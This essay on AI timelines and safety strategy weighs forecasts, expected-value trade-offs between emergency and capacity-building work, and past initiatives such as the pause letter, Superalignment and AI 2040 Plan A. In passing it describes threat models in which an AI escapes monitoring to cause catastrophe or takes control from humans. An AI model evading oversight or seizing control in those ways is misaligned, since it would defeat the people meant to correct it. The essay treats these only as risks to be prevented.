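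Nicholas Decker, who writes an economics blog, argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that there is "no realistic path" to AI killing everyone for at least three years. This is a claim about AI's danger rather than its ability. He thinks the most likely route would be an AI that escapes monitoring long enough to cause a disaster, for example with biological weapons, and that companies can reduce this risk by spending more on monitoring or by delaying when something looks dangerous.

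Decker may be right about the present. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, although it said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That judgement is hard to extend over three years, because at twice the old pace they would bring as much progress as six years did before. Decker also wrote three days before METR published its study. Even if he is right, his claim is no reason to expect slow progress, because AI could automate research in 2027 without killing anyone.

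### Who gains from exaggeration?

*The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people in the field had financial and social reasons to say AGI was near. The claim attracts investment to companies and donations to safety groups, and makes everyone's work seem more important. This can distort forecasts even if nobody lies, because people who believe AGI is near are more likely to join the field and to find funding once there.

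A related charge is that AI companies warn of catastrophe to advertise their products or to get governments to shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Over half of 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in 2024, most of them academics, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but these facts are good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere.

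It is a much weaker answer to Taylor, because people can sincerely fear a danger and still be wrong about when it will come. In the same survey, the median researcher expected AI to first solve a famous open problem in about 2054. So researchers outside the companies shared the insiders' fears, but many disagreed with their timelines.

The outsiders turned out to be wrong on that question. Lifland's record also shows the danger of correcting too much for bias. In 2021 he assumed that people who worried about AI were biased towards short timelines, and his median for AGI was 2060. The next year he found he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, and he moved his median ten years earlier.

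Some incentives favour understating AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy names a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, so the company has a reason to report a figure below two. In August it told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. But Anthropic also had a reason to report faster progress, because it had filed to sell shares to the public that year and investors like fast growth. On the sceptical side, Mechanize, an AI company, paid for Decker's post, though he says this did not affect his views.

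None of this shows which date is right. A known bias is a reason to discount a forecast, and past results help show by how much. Todd's results suggest allowing up to an extra year for what company leaders promise, which is a much smaller discount than most sceptics applied.

### How fast is AI moving?

On the evidence so far, people with short timelines did not overstate the speed of AI progress by much, and most other people understated it. It is reasonable to believe that AI able to replace top researchers will probably arrive within a few years.

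The forecast that it will probably arrive in 2027 is less secure. It depends heavily on one company's data, much of it hidden, and on the assumption that a recent acceleration will continue. The forecasters who made it had also moved their dates by years in both directions since early 2025. Mowshowitz's estimate, a little under even odds, seems about as high as the public evidence can support. Anyone who treats 2027 as settled or rules out the 2030s is overstating the process tempo. But there is now more evidence against ruling out 2027 altogether than against either of those positions.

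## How should beliefs about timing change the choice of safety work?

People who agree that AI able to replace top researchers will probably arrive within a few years can still disagree about what to do. The best choice also depends on leverage, which means how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. To compare initiatives, multiply each one's leverage under each timeline by the probability of that timeline, then add up the results:

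expected value = sum over all timelines of (probability × leverage)

The initiative with the highest total may not be the one that does most good under the likeliest timeline.

In this invented example, a group with a fixed budget has two options. Emergency work, such as testing the safeguards on the next AI models, produces benefits quickly. Building capacity, such as training researchers or founding an institute, takes some years to produce benefits. The numbers measure the good done, in arbitrary units.

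| | If timelines are short | If timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency work | 10 | 2 |
| Building capacity | 1 | 12 |

If *p* is the probability of short timelines, emergency work is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. Building capacity is worth *p* + 12(1 − *p*), or 12 − 11*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10/19, about 53%. A group that can do only one should choose emergency work if it thinks *p* is higher than that. At 60%, for example, emergency work is worth 6.8 and building capacity 5.4.

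The threshold depends on the leverage figures. If emergency work were worth 20 under short timelines instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 34%. The group could then rightly choose emergency work even if it thought short timelines were unlikely.

### Does work do more good when time is short?

Many people in AI safety think there are special reasons to prepare for AI that arrives very soon. Few people are doing this work, so each extra person makes a larger difference. The risk that AI takes control from humans is probably also higher when people have less time to prevent it. The work is also easier to aim, because the companies and techniques involved would be much like today's. Even Toby Ord, who gives long timelines more weight than most people in the field, accepts that short-timelines work has special advantages (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

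These advantages can outweigh a low probability. Suppose an hour of work does three times as much good under short timelines as under long ones. Someone who gives short timelines only a 25% chance should value work for the two cases equally, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. However, a higher risk does not always mean that work does more good. If AI that arrived next year would almost certainly cause a disaster whatever anyone did, preparing for that case would achieve little.

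In the Forethought research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor gave further reasons for doubt. They compared scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They pointed out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. The leverage of this work is therefore the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover, and the usual argument leaves out the second factor.

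Each of them estimated that factor as the chance of overcoming the main obstacles to an excellent future if AI does not take over. The obstacles include a seizure of power by fewer than twenty people, a great-power war, and leaders with bad values.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both rank the 2035 case highest. They think AI would improve very fast in the 2027 case, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. They also think China would be more likely to lead in AI by 2045, and they expect a worse future under authoritarian governments. On these figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

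The estimates are too rough to settle which date matters most. Taylor's figure for 2027 is nearly five times MacAskill's, and her separate estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14. MacAskill and Taylor say that on a different day they might have ranked 2027 first. But they are right to include the second factor, which could plausibly be large enough to change which date matters most.

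They also think that more time would give safety groups more resources. Effective altruism, the movement that supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by roughly 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources in 2035 would be two to six times what they were in 2027. But governments and other funders would probably spend more too, so the movement's share of the total effort might still fall.

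Their advice therefore depends on the person. Researchers and policy experts who can start at once should probably concentrate on short timelines, in which skilled people are scarcer than money. Funders should plan for a date nearer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups that use AI, should plan for 2045. That work matters only if humans keep control, which the two authors think is more likely with more time to prepare.

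MacAskill and Taylor deliberately left out how likely each date is. Forecasts have moved earlier since January, so a funder could accept all their estimates and still put 2027 first, if they thought 2027 was likely enough to make up for its lower leverage.

### Betting and hedging

In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord argues that almost nobody should be confident about the date. Well-informed experts disagree so widely that anyone with a narrow forecast must assume they see more clearly than their peers, which they can expect to be true only about half the time. Some experts associated with early dates are also less certain than people assume. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later. By that forecast, someone who planned only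 for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% range ran from three years to a hundred. He kept that median in an interview recorded in July 2026. His forecast is later than those that expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 partly because his threshold is higher. He thinks even a superintelligent AI might at first lack the experience that senior jobs need, and that gaining it could take from six months to twenty years.

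Planning for one date can mean ignoring options that would be valuable at another. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin 2026), Ord gave the example of Europeans trying to build an alternative to the American AI companies. He said there is no point in this if AI is two years away, but it could be the most important thing they do if AI is ten years away.

The invented example can show why a group might divide its money. So far it has assumed that the last pound does as much good as the first. Usually the best opportunities go first, so suppose instead that results grow with the square root of spending, and four times the money does twice the good. If a group puts a share *x* of its budget into emergency work, it achieves:

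(2 + 8*p*)√*x* + (12 − 11*p*)√(1 − *x*)

The best share for emergency work is its squared expected value divided by the sum of both options' squared expected values. When *p* is 60%, that gives 6.8² ÷ (6.8² + 5.4²), or about 61%. The group achieves an expected value of 8.7 with this split, but only 6.8 if it puts everything into emergency work. An even split achieves 8.6, so the exact share matters little. Believing that short timelines are slightly more likely than not is therefore a poor reason to do only emergency work.

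Returns don't always diminish like this. An institute with half the staff it needs may achieve almost nothing, and in that case a small group does better to concentrate its money.

Hedging also limits the damage from a bad forecast. Suppose a group puts the chance of short timelines at 90% when the evidence supports only 30%, or the reverse. The table shows how much value the group loses compared with one that has the right probability and makes the best choice available.

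| | Everything on one option, constant returns | Everything on one option, square-root returns | Best split for the group's belief, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 90%, should be 30% | 4.3 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Believes 30%, should be 90% | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.4 |

Overstating and understating the urgency can both do harm. Understating it does more harm here if the group commits all its effort to one plan, because building capacity achieves almost nothing if AI arrives soon. With different payoffs, overstating it could do more harm.

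A group that puts the probability at 90% would spend about 95% of its budget on emergency work. The 5% left for capacity is a small hedge, but it still reduces the group's loss from 5.3 to 3.5, because the first money spent on capacity does the most good. With errors this large, a group would do better to ignore forecasts and split its money evenly, which would lose only 0.5 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

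A long project can still be the better choice if it would do enough good. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord thinks a five-year project could lose a fifth or even half of its value to the risk that transformative AI arrives before it pays off. If the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative, it is still much better. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

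Ord's main example is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. He and MacAskill launched it in 2009, and seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. The example shows how much a slow project can grow, but Ord chose a project that succeeded. Someone founding an organisation now should also allow for the chance that it fails for reasons unrelated to AI.

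### Who should hedge?

Even if the field as a whole should cover several timelines, each organisation need not. Some people want each project to be useful whenever AI arrives, but Ord prefers specialisation. He thinks governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeline, while people well placed to achieve something soon should keep working on it. Someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might come first.

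Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, also thinks that people with the same forecast should specialise in different timelines. Someone already at a leading AI company can do the most if AI comes soon, whereas a school pupil will have more influence if it comes later.

The square-root example supports specialisation, but only if people know what others are doing. Suppose the chance of short timelines is 60% and the whole field already spends 90% of its money on emergency work, compared with the ideal 61%. An extra pound would then do about 2.4 times as much good if spent on building capacity rather than on emergency work. A small organisation should therefore spend all its money on building capacity, even though it thinks short timelines are more likely than not. If the field were spending only 20% on emergency work, the same organisation should put all its money there instead.

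A government or a dominant funder can't leave the hedging to others, because its own choices largely determine the overall mix of short- and long-timeline work. Smaller groups may each assume that somebody else is covering the long timelines. Nobody seems to know the mix well. Delaney suggests measuring it, which would also test Ord's suspicion that the field is betting too heavily on early dates.

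Specialisation also works only if people tolerate colleagues who make different bets. The Comintern imposed one line on all its national parties, when they could have tried different tactics towards the socialists and all learned from the results. When Guttmann drew lessons from his Czech party's successful cooperation with socialists, the party expelled him.

### The cost of a failed date

A warning that names a date can affect safety work long after the date has passed. If someone says that AI will transform the world by 2028 and it doesn't, officials may take the next warning less seriously, even if that one is right.

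Suppose the emergency work in the invented example includes a public warning that names a year. If timelines are short, the warning comes true, and little time remains for reputation to matter. If timelines are long, the warning fails and damages later work by an amount *c*. This lowers the value of emergency work under long timelines from 2 to 2 − *c* and raises the threshold for choosing it from 10/19 to (10 + *c*)/(19 + *c*). If *c* is 3, emergency work does slightly more harm than good under long timelines, and the threshold rises from 53% to 59%.

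Much of this damage might fall on other people, since officials may not tell safety groups apart. A group that counted only its own results would keep using the 53% threshold. If it put the chance of short timelines at 56%, it would choose the emergency campaign, although building capacity would help the field more.

The group could also do the emergency work without naming a year. Testing safeguards doesn't require a public prediction, and officials can take precautions against something that will probably not happen soon. At a 60% chance of short timelines and with *c* at 3, the expected damage from naming a year is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Naming a year is therefore worthwhile only if the attention it attracts would raise the value of the emergency work by more than 2 if timelines are short.

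The best evidence that dates and confident claims attract attention comes from climate change. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. The review covered 79 predictions, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970 (Labroots, 2021). So a careful forecaster may lose less credibility but reach fewer people. They also found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did, so the difference in visibility may partly reflect who was speaking.

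Rode also said that a string of failed apocalyptic forecasts "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science". This is plausible, but the study examined forecasts and their visibility and did not test whether people lost trust. Governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, after decades of such forecasts, so any loss of trust didn't prevent them from acting, though it may have delayed them.

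For AI, the evidence is mostly opinion. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus warns that people who say AGI is near may create a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when it does arrive. Ord expects some of this during 2027, because many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. He observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

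Kokotajlo's experience suggests that one missed date need not ruin a forecaster's reputation. When the press reported that he had moved his dates back, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* still credited him with an accurate 2021 forecast of the chatbot boom. But this is one sympathetic article, and a forecaster without such a record might fare worse.

People who say that AI is far away can also lose credibility. Since 2025, most measurable forecasts have predicted slower progress than occurred, so officials who relied on them have some reason to trust those forecasters less. If timelines are short, this loss of trust may matter more than a failed warning, because an official who discovers the mistake late will have little time to find better advice.

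An undated forecast, like the Comintern's of 1928, is hard to test, and officials need some idea of timing to decide what to do now. A forecaster can give them a probability for each of several years and update those probabilities in public. Some listeners will still remember only one year, but the published forecast makes it easier to show what the forecaster said.

### Would better forecasts change the choice?

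Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy for about a decade and was then at OpenAI, thought people in the field overestimated the value of better forecasts of AGI timelines. He argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that most useful actions are the same across a reasonable range of timelines. His examples included basic safety research, better risk assessment, starting serious regulation, and getting capable people into companies and governments.

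A third option in the invented example shows how this could be true. Suppose this option is worth 8 whether timelines are short or long, and returns are again constant. It beats building capacity when the chance of short timelines is above 36%, and emergency work when that chance is below 75%. A group whose estimate rose from 40% to 70% would have no reason to change its plans.

Brundage also drew on his own experience. He and his colleagues had been confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this in advance hadn't helped them prepare very much. They still had to study each system's particular risks and coordinate with other organisations as events unfolded, and to persuade people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. He thought sceptics who had dismissed the existing evidence were unlikely to be persuaded by slightly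 more. He added that spending time on speculative forecasts could harm the field's reputation, though he considered this his weakest argument.

He was right that much safety work is useful on any timeline, but some choices do depend on the date. MacAskill and Taylor list several:

- recruiting secondary school and university students
- supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may later win more powerful ones
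- building a network of AI safety researchers in China
- investing in the companies that currently lead in AI

The first three usually need years to produce results, while the investments are safest if AI arrives before other companies can overtake the leaders. Brundage said realistic examples of timelines leading to very different policies would change his mind, and these are reasonable candidates.

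He also made an exception for extreme cases, such as AI that is one year away rather than a hundred. In 2022 few forecasters gave the one-year case much weight. Now some of the best-informed think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A student deciding whether to start a four-year doctorate has good reason to care whether they are right.

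## Which AI safety initiatives rested on short timelines, and how have they turned out?

A payoff table can show how a forecast should change a choice, but a real initiative can fail for reasons unrelated to its forecast. Judging how much timing mattered in a given case requires knowing what claim about timing people relied on, what they would have done without it, what happened, and what else could explain the result.

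### The six-month letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

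The letter gave no date for human-level AI. Its case for urgency was that companies were building systems faster than anyone could learn to understand or control them. Someone who expected decades of gradual progress could still have wanted audits and safety rules, but would have had little reason to stop training at once.

No leading company paused, and no government required one to. Musk announced his own AI company that July. The companies had strong commercial reasons to continue, and nobody could force them to stop or check that they had. Those obstacles would have existed whatever the true timeline was.

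Some critics thought the letter came too early. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's review of that year's debate, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading developers keep going until they are about to build something dangerous, then stop and use their lead for safety work. For example, if the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West should pause for just under two years. On this view, a pause in 2023 would have used up some of the lead too soon. Alexander acknowledged that nobody may know when that point has come or how big the lead is.

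Later forecasts partly support the critics, since even the fastest now put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, about four years after the letter. But companies and governments could have used a six-month pause in 2023 to set up audits that would be useful today. Because the pause never happened, nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

The letter did attract attention. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a complete halt in a Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He thought six months was far too little. One person discussing the article said that researchers had been having this debate for years, but most of the public had never heard of it until that week.

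### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling it. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The four-year deadline left people little time to solve a problem of unknown difficulty, so the team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and run it on a very large scale. They would first need ways to train an AI on tasks that people can't grade, and ways to check that the training had worked. In December 2023 they published an early experiment in which a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, to mimic people supervising an AI smarter than themselves.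 On language tasks GPT-4 did far better than its supervisor, reaching roughly the level of GPT-3.5. The method worked less well on the kind of data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

Without the deadline, Leike's existing group would probably have carried on with less ambitious research.

In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its planned four years. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's requests, that OpenAI had never supplied the 20% of computing power it had promised.

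None of this happened because anyone found that superintelligence was further away. The July 2027 deadline has not yet passed, and the AI Futures Project now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in that same year. The team's weakness was that it relied on a promise it could not enforce. It had few alternatives, because only a handful of companies had the models it wanted to study. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

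### Did warnings speed up the race?

Anyone who warns that superintelligence would be dangerous also implies that it would be extremely powerful, which may appeal to people who want power or money. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that safety advocates had helped start the race they feared by giving such warnings, and would do so again by lobbying governments.

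His evidence about the companies is fairly detailed:

- Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events.
- Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference run by the Future of Life Institute, and helped found OpenAI months later.
- Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.
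- From 2015 until about 2022, leaders of the effective altruism movement supported efforts to recruit researchers for these companies.

Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether publicity might encourage people to build the technology. Both thought this entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. He adds that several prominent advocates have since said they regret helping to launch the companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which argues for more public campaigning, also accepts that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

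This is good evidence that the warnings influenced important founders and investors, but weaker evidence that they made AI arrive much sooner. Neural networks were already improving rapidly by 2012, computing power was getting cheaper, and Google was investing heavily, so other people might have built similar systems a little later, though it is hard to estimate how much later.

Short timelines explain only part of this history. An investor who heard that superintelligence was possible and would matter enormously had a reason to act even if it was decades away. Landau-Taylor himself observes that the movement's leading thinkers were less committed to early dates than their followers were.

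The second half of his argument depends more on a near date. He predicted that if advocates persuaded the US government that AI was too important to leave to companies, it would develop AI for military purposes instead of halting it through regulation. An official who expects superintelligence in three years has less time to negotiate with rivals and more reason to try to beat them. Advocates could have asked for testing and reporting rules without making any claim about dates, on the grounds that companies should show their products are safe.

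Nearly two years later, private companies still build the leading American models. The prediction had no date, so it could still come true, but the harm is hypothetical so far. Some governments have also responded as advocates hoped. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits work inside government with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and with the British AI Security Institute, which recruited technical staff from leading companies. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act.

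Landau-Taylor also argued that buying time would do no good, because American institutions were getting worse and a less competent government would have to deal with AI that came later. But technical research can accumulate even while governments decline, and a reader replying to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* pointed out that slower development would leave more time to respond to warning signs and fix mistakes. Landau-Taylor wrote that the advocates' urgency was "widely assumed but never justified". Forecasters have since published their reasoning in detail, and most of the forecasts that can be checked predicted slower progress than occurred.

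### The dispute over a public movement

By 2025 more people in AI safety wanted a mass movement. Private persuasion was making little progress against the Trump administration and industry lobbyists, and they thought they had little time left to try something else. If they had expected more time, they might have continued expert advocacy and waited for a friendlier government.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, whereas the right AI policy changes with the technology. A movement organised around stopping at GPT-4's level, for example, would already have an unworkable demand. Its members also could not tell whether they were succeeding, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction going down. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and switch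 from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expected an AI safety movement to drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies.

Leicht also feared that it would lead politicians to doubt that the field's public support was genuine. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he doubted that popular opposition to the ban would have influenced them as much if safety groups had visibly organised it. He also feared that opponents could discredit the field's experts by associating them with the movement's worst behaviour. He preferred narrower groups that campaign on particular issues, such as the youth organisation Encode.

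People who wanted a movement replied that it could not wait. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies would shape the result. A network of pro-industry campaign groups had reported raising more than $75 million. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, responded to the worry about bad policy in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She argued that a mistaken regulation would most likely slow AI down unintentionally, and that this does very little harm compared with regulating too weakly.

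The results so far are mixed. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew about 200 people, making it the largest AI safety protest in American history, and that earlier ones had drawn about 25. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025, demanding that Google agree to stop releasing models if everyone else did. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined, and he answered "I think so". Trazzi counts this as a success, but Hassabis might have given the same answer without the hunger strike.

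Some evidence also supports Leicht's worries. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. The group condemned the attack. Leicht had warned about this kind of event, but the heads of AI companies still endorsed a slowdown five months later.

His prediction about drift fits the campaigns against data centres, which have been far more successful than the protests about superintelligence. Local opposition led developers to cancel more than 25 projects in 2025, though at least one developer then proposed a similar project a hundred miles away. Opponents most often cite water use, which Understanding AI considers a much exaggerated problem. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive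 AI legislation, but the bill had almost no chance of becoming law.

Being associated with radicals can help moderates as well as hurt them. Transformer gives the example of Insulate Britain, which became unpopular for blocking major roads. Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that the blockades drew much more attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen, but only if the public can tell moderates from radicals, which he thinks is unlikely when both depend on the same funders.

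Short timelines can hurt or help a movement. British campaigners against the slave trade formed their committee in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, then took about three more decades to abolish slavery itself. If AI is two years away, a movement that grows at that speed will be too late. But people can organise much faster when they feel threatened.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a plan. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the agreement has four principles:

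1. **Buy time.** Governments prohibit the very rapid progress that could follow once AI automates AI research.
2. **Make research transparent.** Companies publish their research, but customers' conversations stay private.
3. **Spread the technology.** Companies in several countries reach similar levels, so that nobody gains an overwhelming lead.
4. **Keep it reversible.** Each side can destroy the other's newer hardware if the deal collapses.

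The fourth principle deals with a danger that a pause creates. Computing power keeps growing while research is slow, so if the deal collapsed after some years, the rivals could race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had before.

The group thinks inspectors could verify the deal, because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Monitoring equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new centre. Even with this slowdown, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by 2036–37.

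The plan depends on short timelines. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so an agreement that held superintelligence back until 2040 would gain about a decade. If superintelligence were going to arrive in 2060, the same agreement would gain nothing, and governments would do better to fund research and build institutions. Like Superalignment, the plan relies on trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability to do most of the alignment research. But Kokotajlo allows about ten years for this work, and says that even that would probably not be enough if only people did it.

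So far there is no agreement. The group puts the chance of an agreement like the one it proposes at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the plan in place. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects common objections, including that America would never agree, that China would never agree, and that the plan is much too fast or much too slow. If neither government agrees, the reason will probably be politics, since a government could believe every date in the plan and still distrust its rival.

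The AI Futures Project has since called for an immediate pause, which is consistent with its forecasts. In the plan's scenario, a president chooses to seek a deal in 2028 or 2029, which might be too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the group now expects. If that forecast is wrong, an immediate pause is much less urgent, but there is still a case for preparing an agreement.

### Which of these were mistakes?

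An initiative can fail without having been a mistake, because reasonable bets sometimes lose. Critics have also accused some initiatives of causing harm that has not happened or that nobody can measure.

| Initiative | What the evidence shows | What remains an allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter | It did not produce a pause. | A pause in 2023 would have wasted the West's lead. |
| Superalignment | The team relied on a promise of resources that it could not enforce. | Four years was the wrong deadline. |
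| Early support for AI companies | Safety advocates helped to inspire, fund and staff companies they now consider dangerous. | AI arrived much sooner because of it. |
| Warning governments | The policy gains were fragile. | Governments will respond with a military race. |
| Public movement | Protests about superintelligence have stayed small. | A movement will discredit experts or abandon its original aim. |
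| *AI 2040: Plan A* | No government has adopted it. | Neither the United States nor China could ever agree to it. |

The strongest evidence of a mistake concerns early support for AI companies, which several of the people involved now regret. Advocates supported these companies mainly because they expected superintelligence to matter enormously and wanted careful people to build it, reasons that did not require believing it was close. None of these cases shows that people did harm by expecting AI too soon.

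### The political response of 2026

The Comintern's leaders expected workers to respond to the crisis much faster than they did, while AI safety advocates may have made the opposite mistake and underestimated how quickly the public and politicians would respond.

Scott Alexander recalled in October 2026 that until about 2023 the AI safety community had thought a global pause very unlikely. Other evidence supports his memory. Nora Belrose, who wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* during the 2023 debate, called a global pause "highly unlikely to happen". MIRI had concentrated on technical research for most of its history, but in 2023 it changed its strategy to seek an international halt, after growing interest among policymakers made strong regulation seem more achievable.

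The response became much stronger in 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training large models, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in a letter that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, thinks most people who had recently begun to worry about AI probably did so because of this letter. Four days later Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for a global slowdown. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) notes that Altman and Musk both reacted favourably.

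Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the legislation Amodei called for in November. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The legislation would also include a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely, and a broader requirement to pace progress. Amodei wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

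AI was also an issue in that month's US midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), found candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. People with short timelines worry most about other dangers, although laws passed to address these issues can also help with those dangers. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests, but that strong legislation had become much more likely.

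It is harder to show that short timelines caused the earlier neglect of public campaigns. According to Transformer, the field avoided publicity mainly because it feared starting a race, and many of its members thought a small group of clever people could solve the problem with research and private influence. Some people did dismiss slow political work because they expected AI soon, but others who expected it soon were among the first to call for a halt. *Stop AI Now*, for example, argues for beginning at once because a halt would take time to arrange. The United States would have to decide to stop, then reach an agreement with China and persuade other countries to join.

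The low estimates of the chance of a global pause may also still prove right. No binding pause exists, Congress has not passed Amodei's proposals, and he could withdraw his support if his competitors refused to slow down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his first essay. Researchers still disagree about whether one company should stop first. Irving (2026) recommends this in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, provided the company can resume if nobody follows. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and Mowshowitz agrees.

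So the evidence supports only a limited version of the charge. Many people in the field underrated how quickly voters, politicians and company leaders would start to take AI seriously, but nobody has yet shown that they also underrated the chance of a binding agreement.

They might have anticipated the change in opinion by thinking about the two tempos together. If AI improves very quickly, more people will see it do alarming things, and some will demand action. Amodei says that the speed of recent progress changed his mind. So someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years should not assume that politics will continue at its usual pace. The response may still come too late, because governments need time to turn alarm into enforceable law, and fast progress leaves them less time.

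## Does urgency set AI safety groups against their likely allies?

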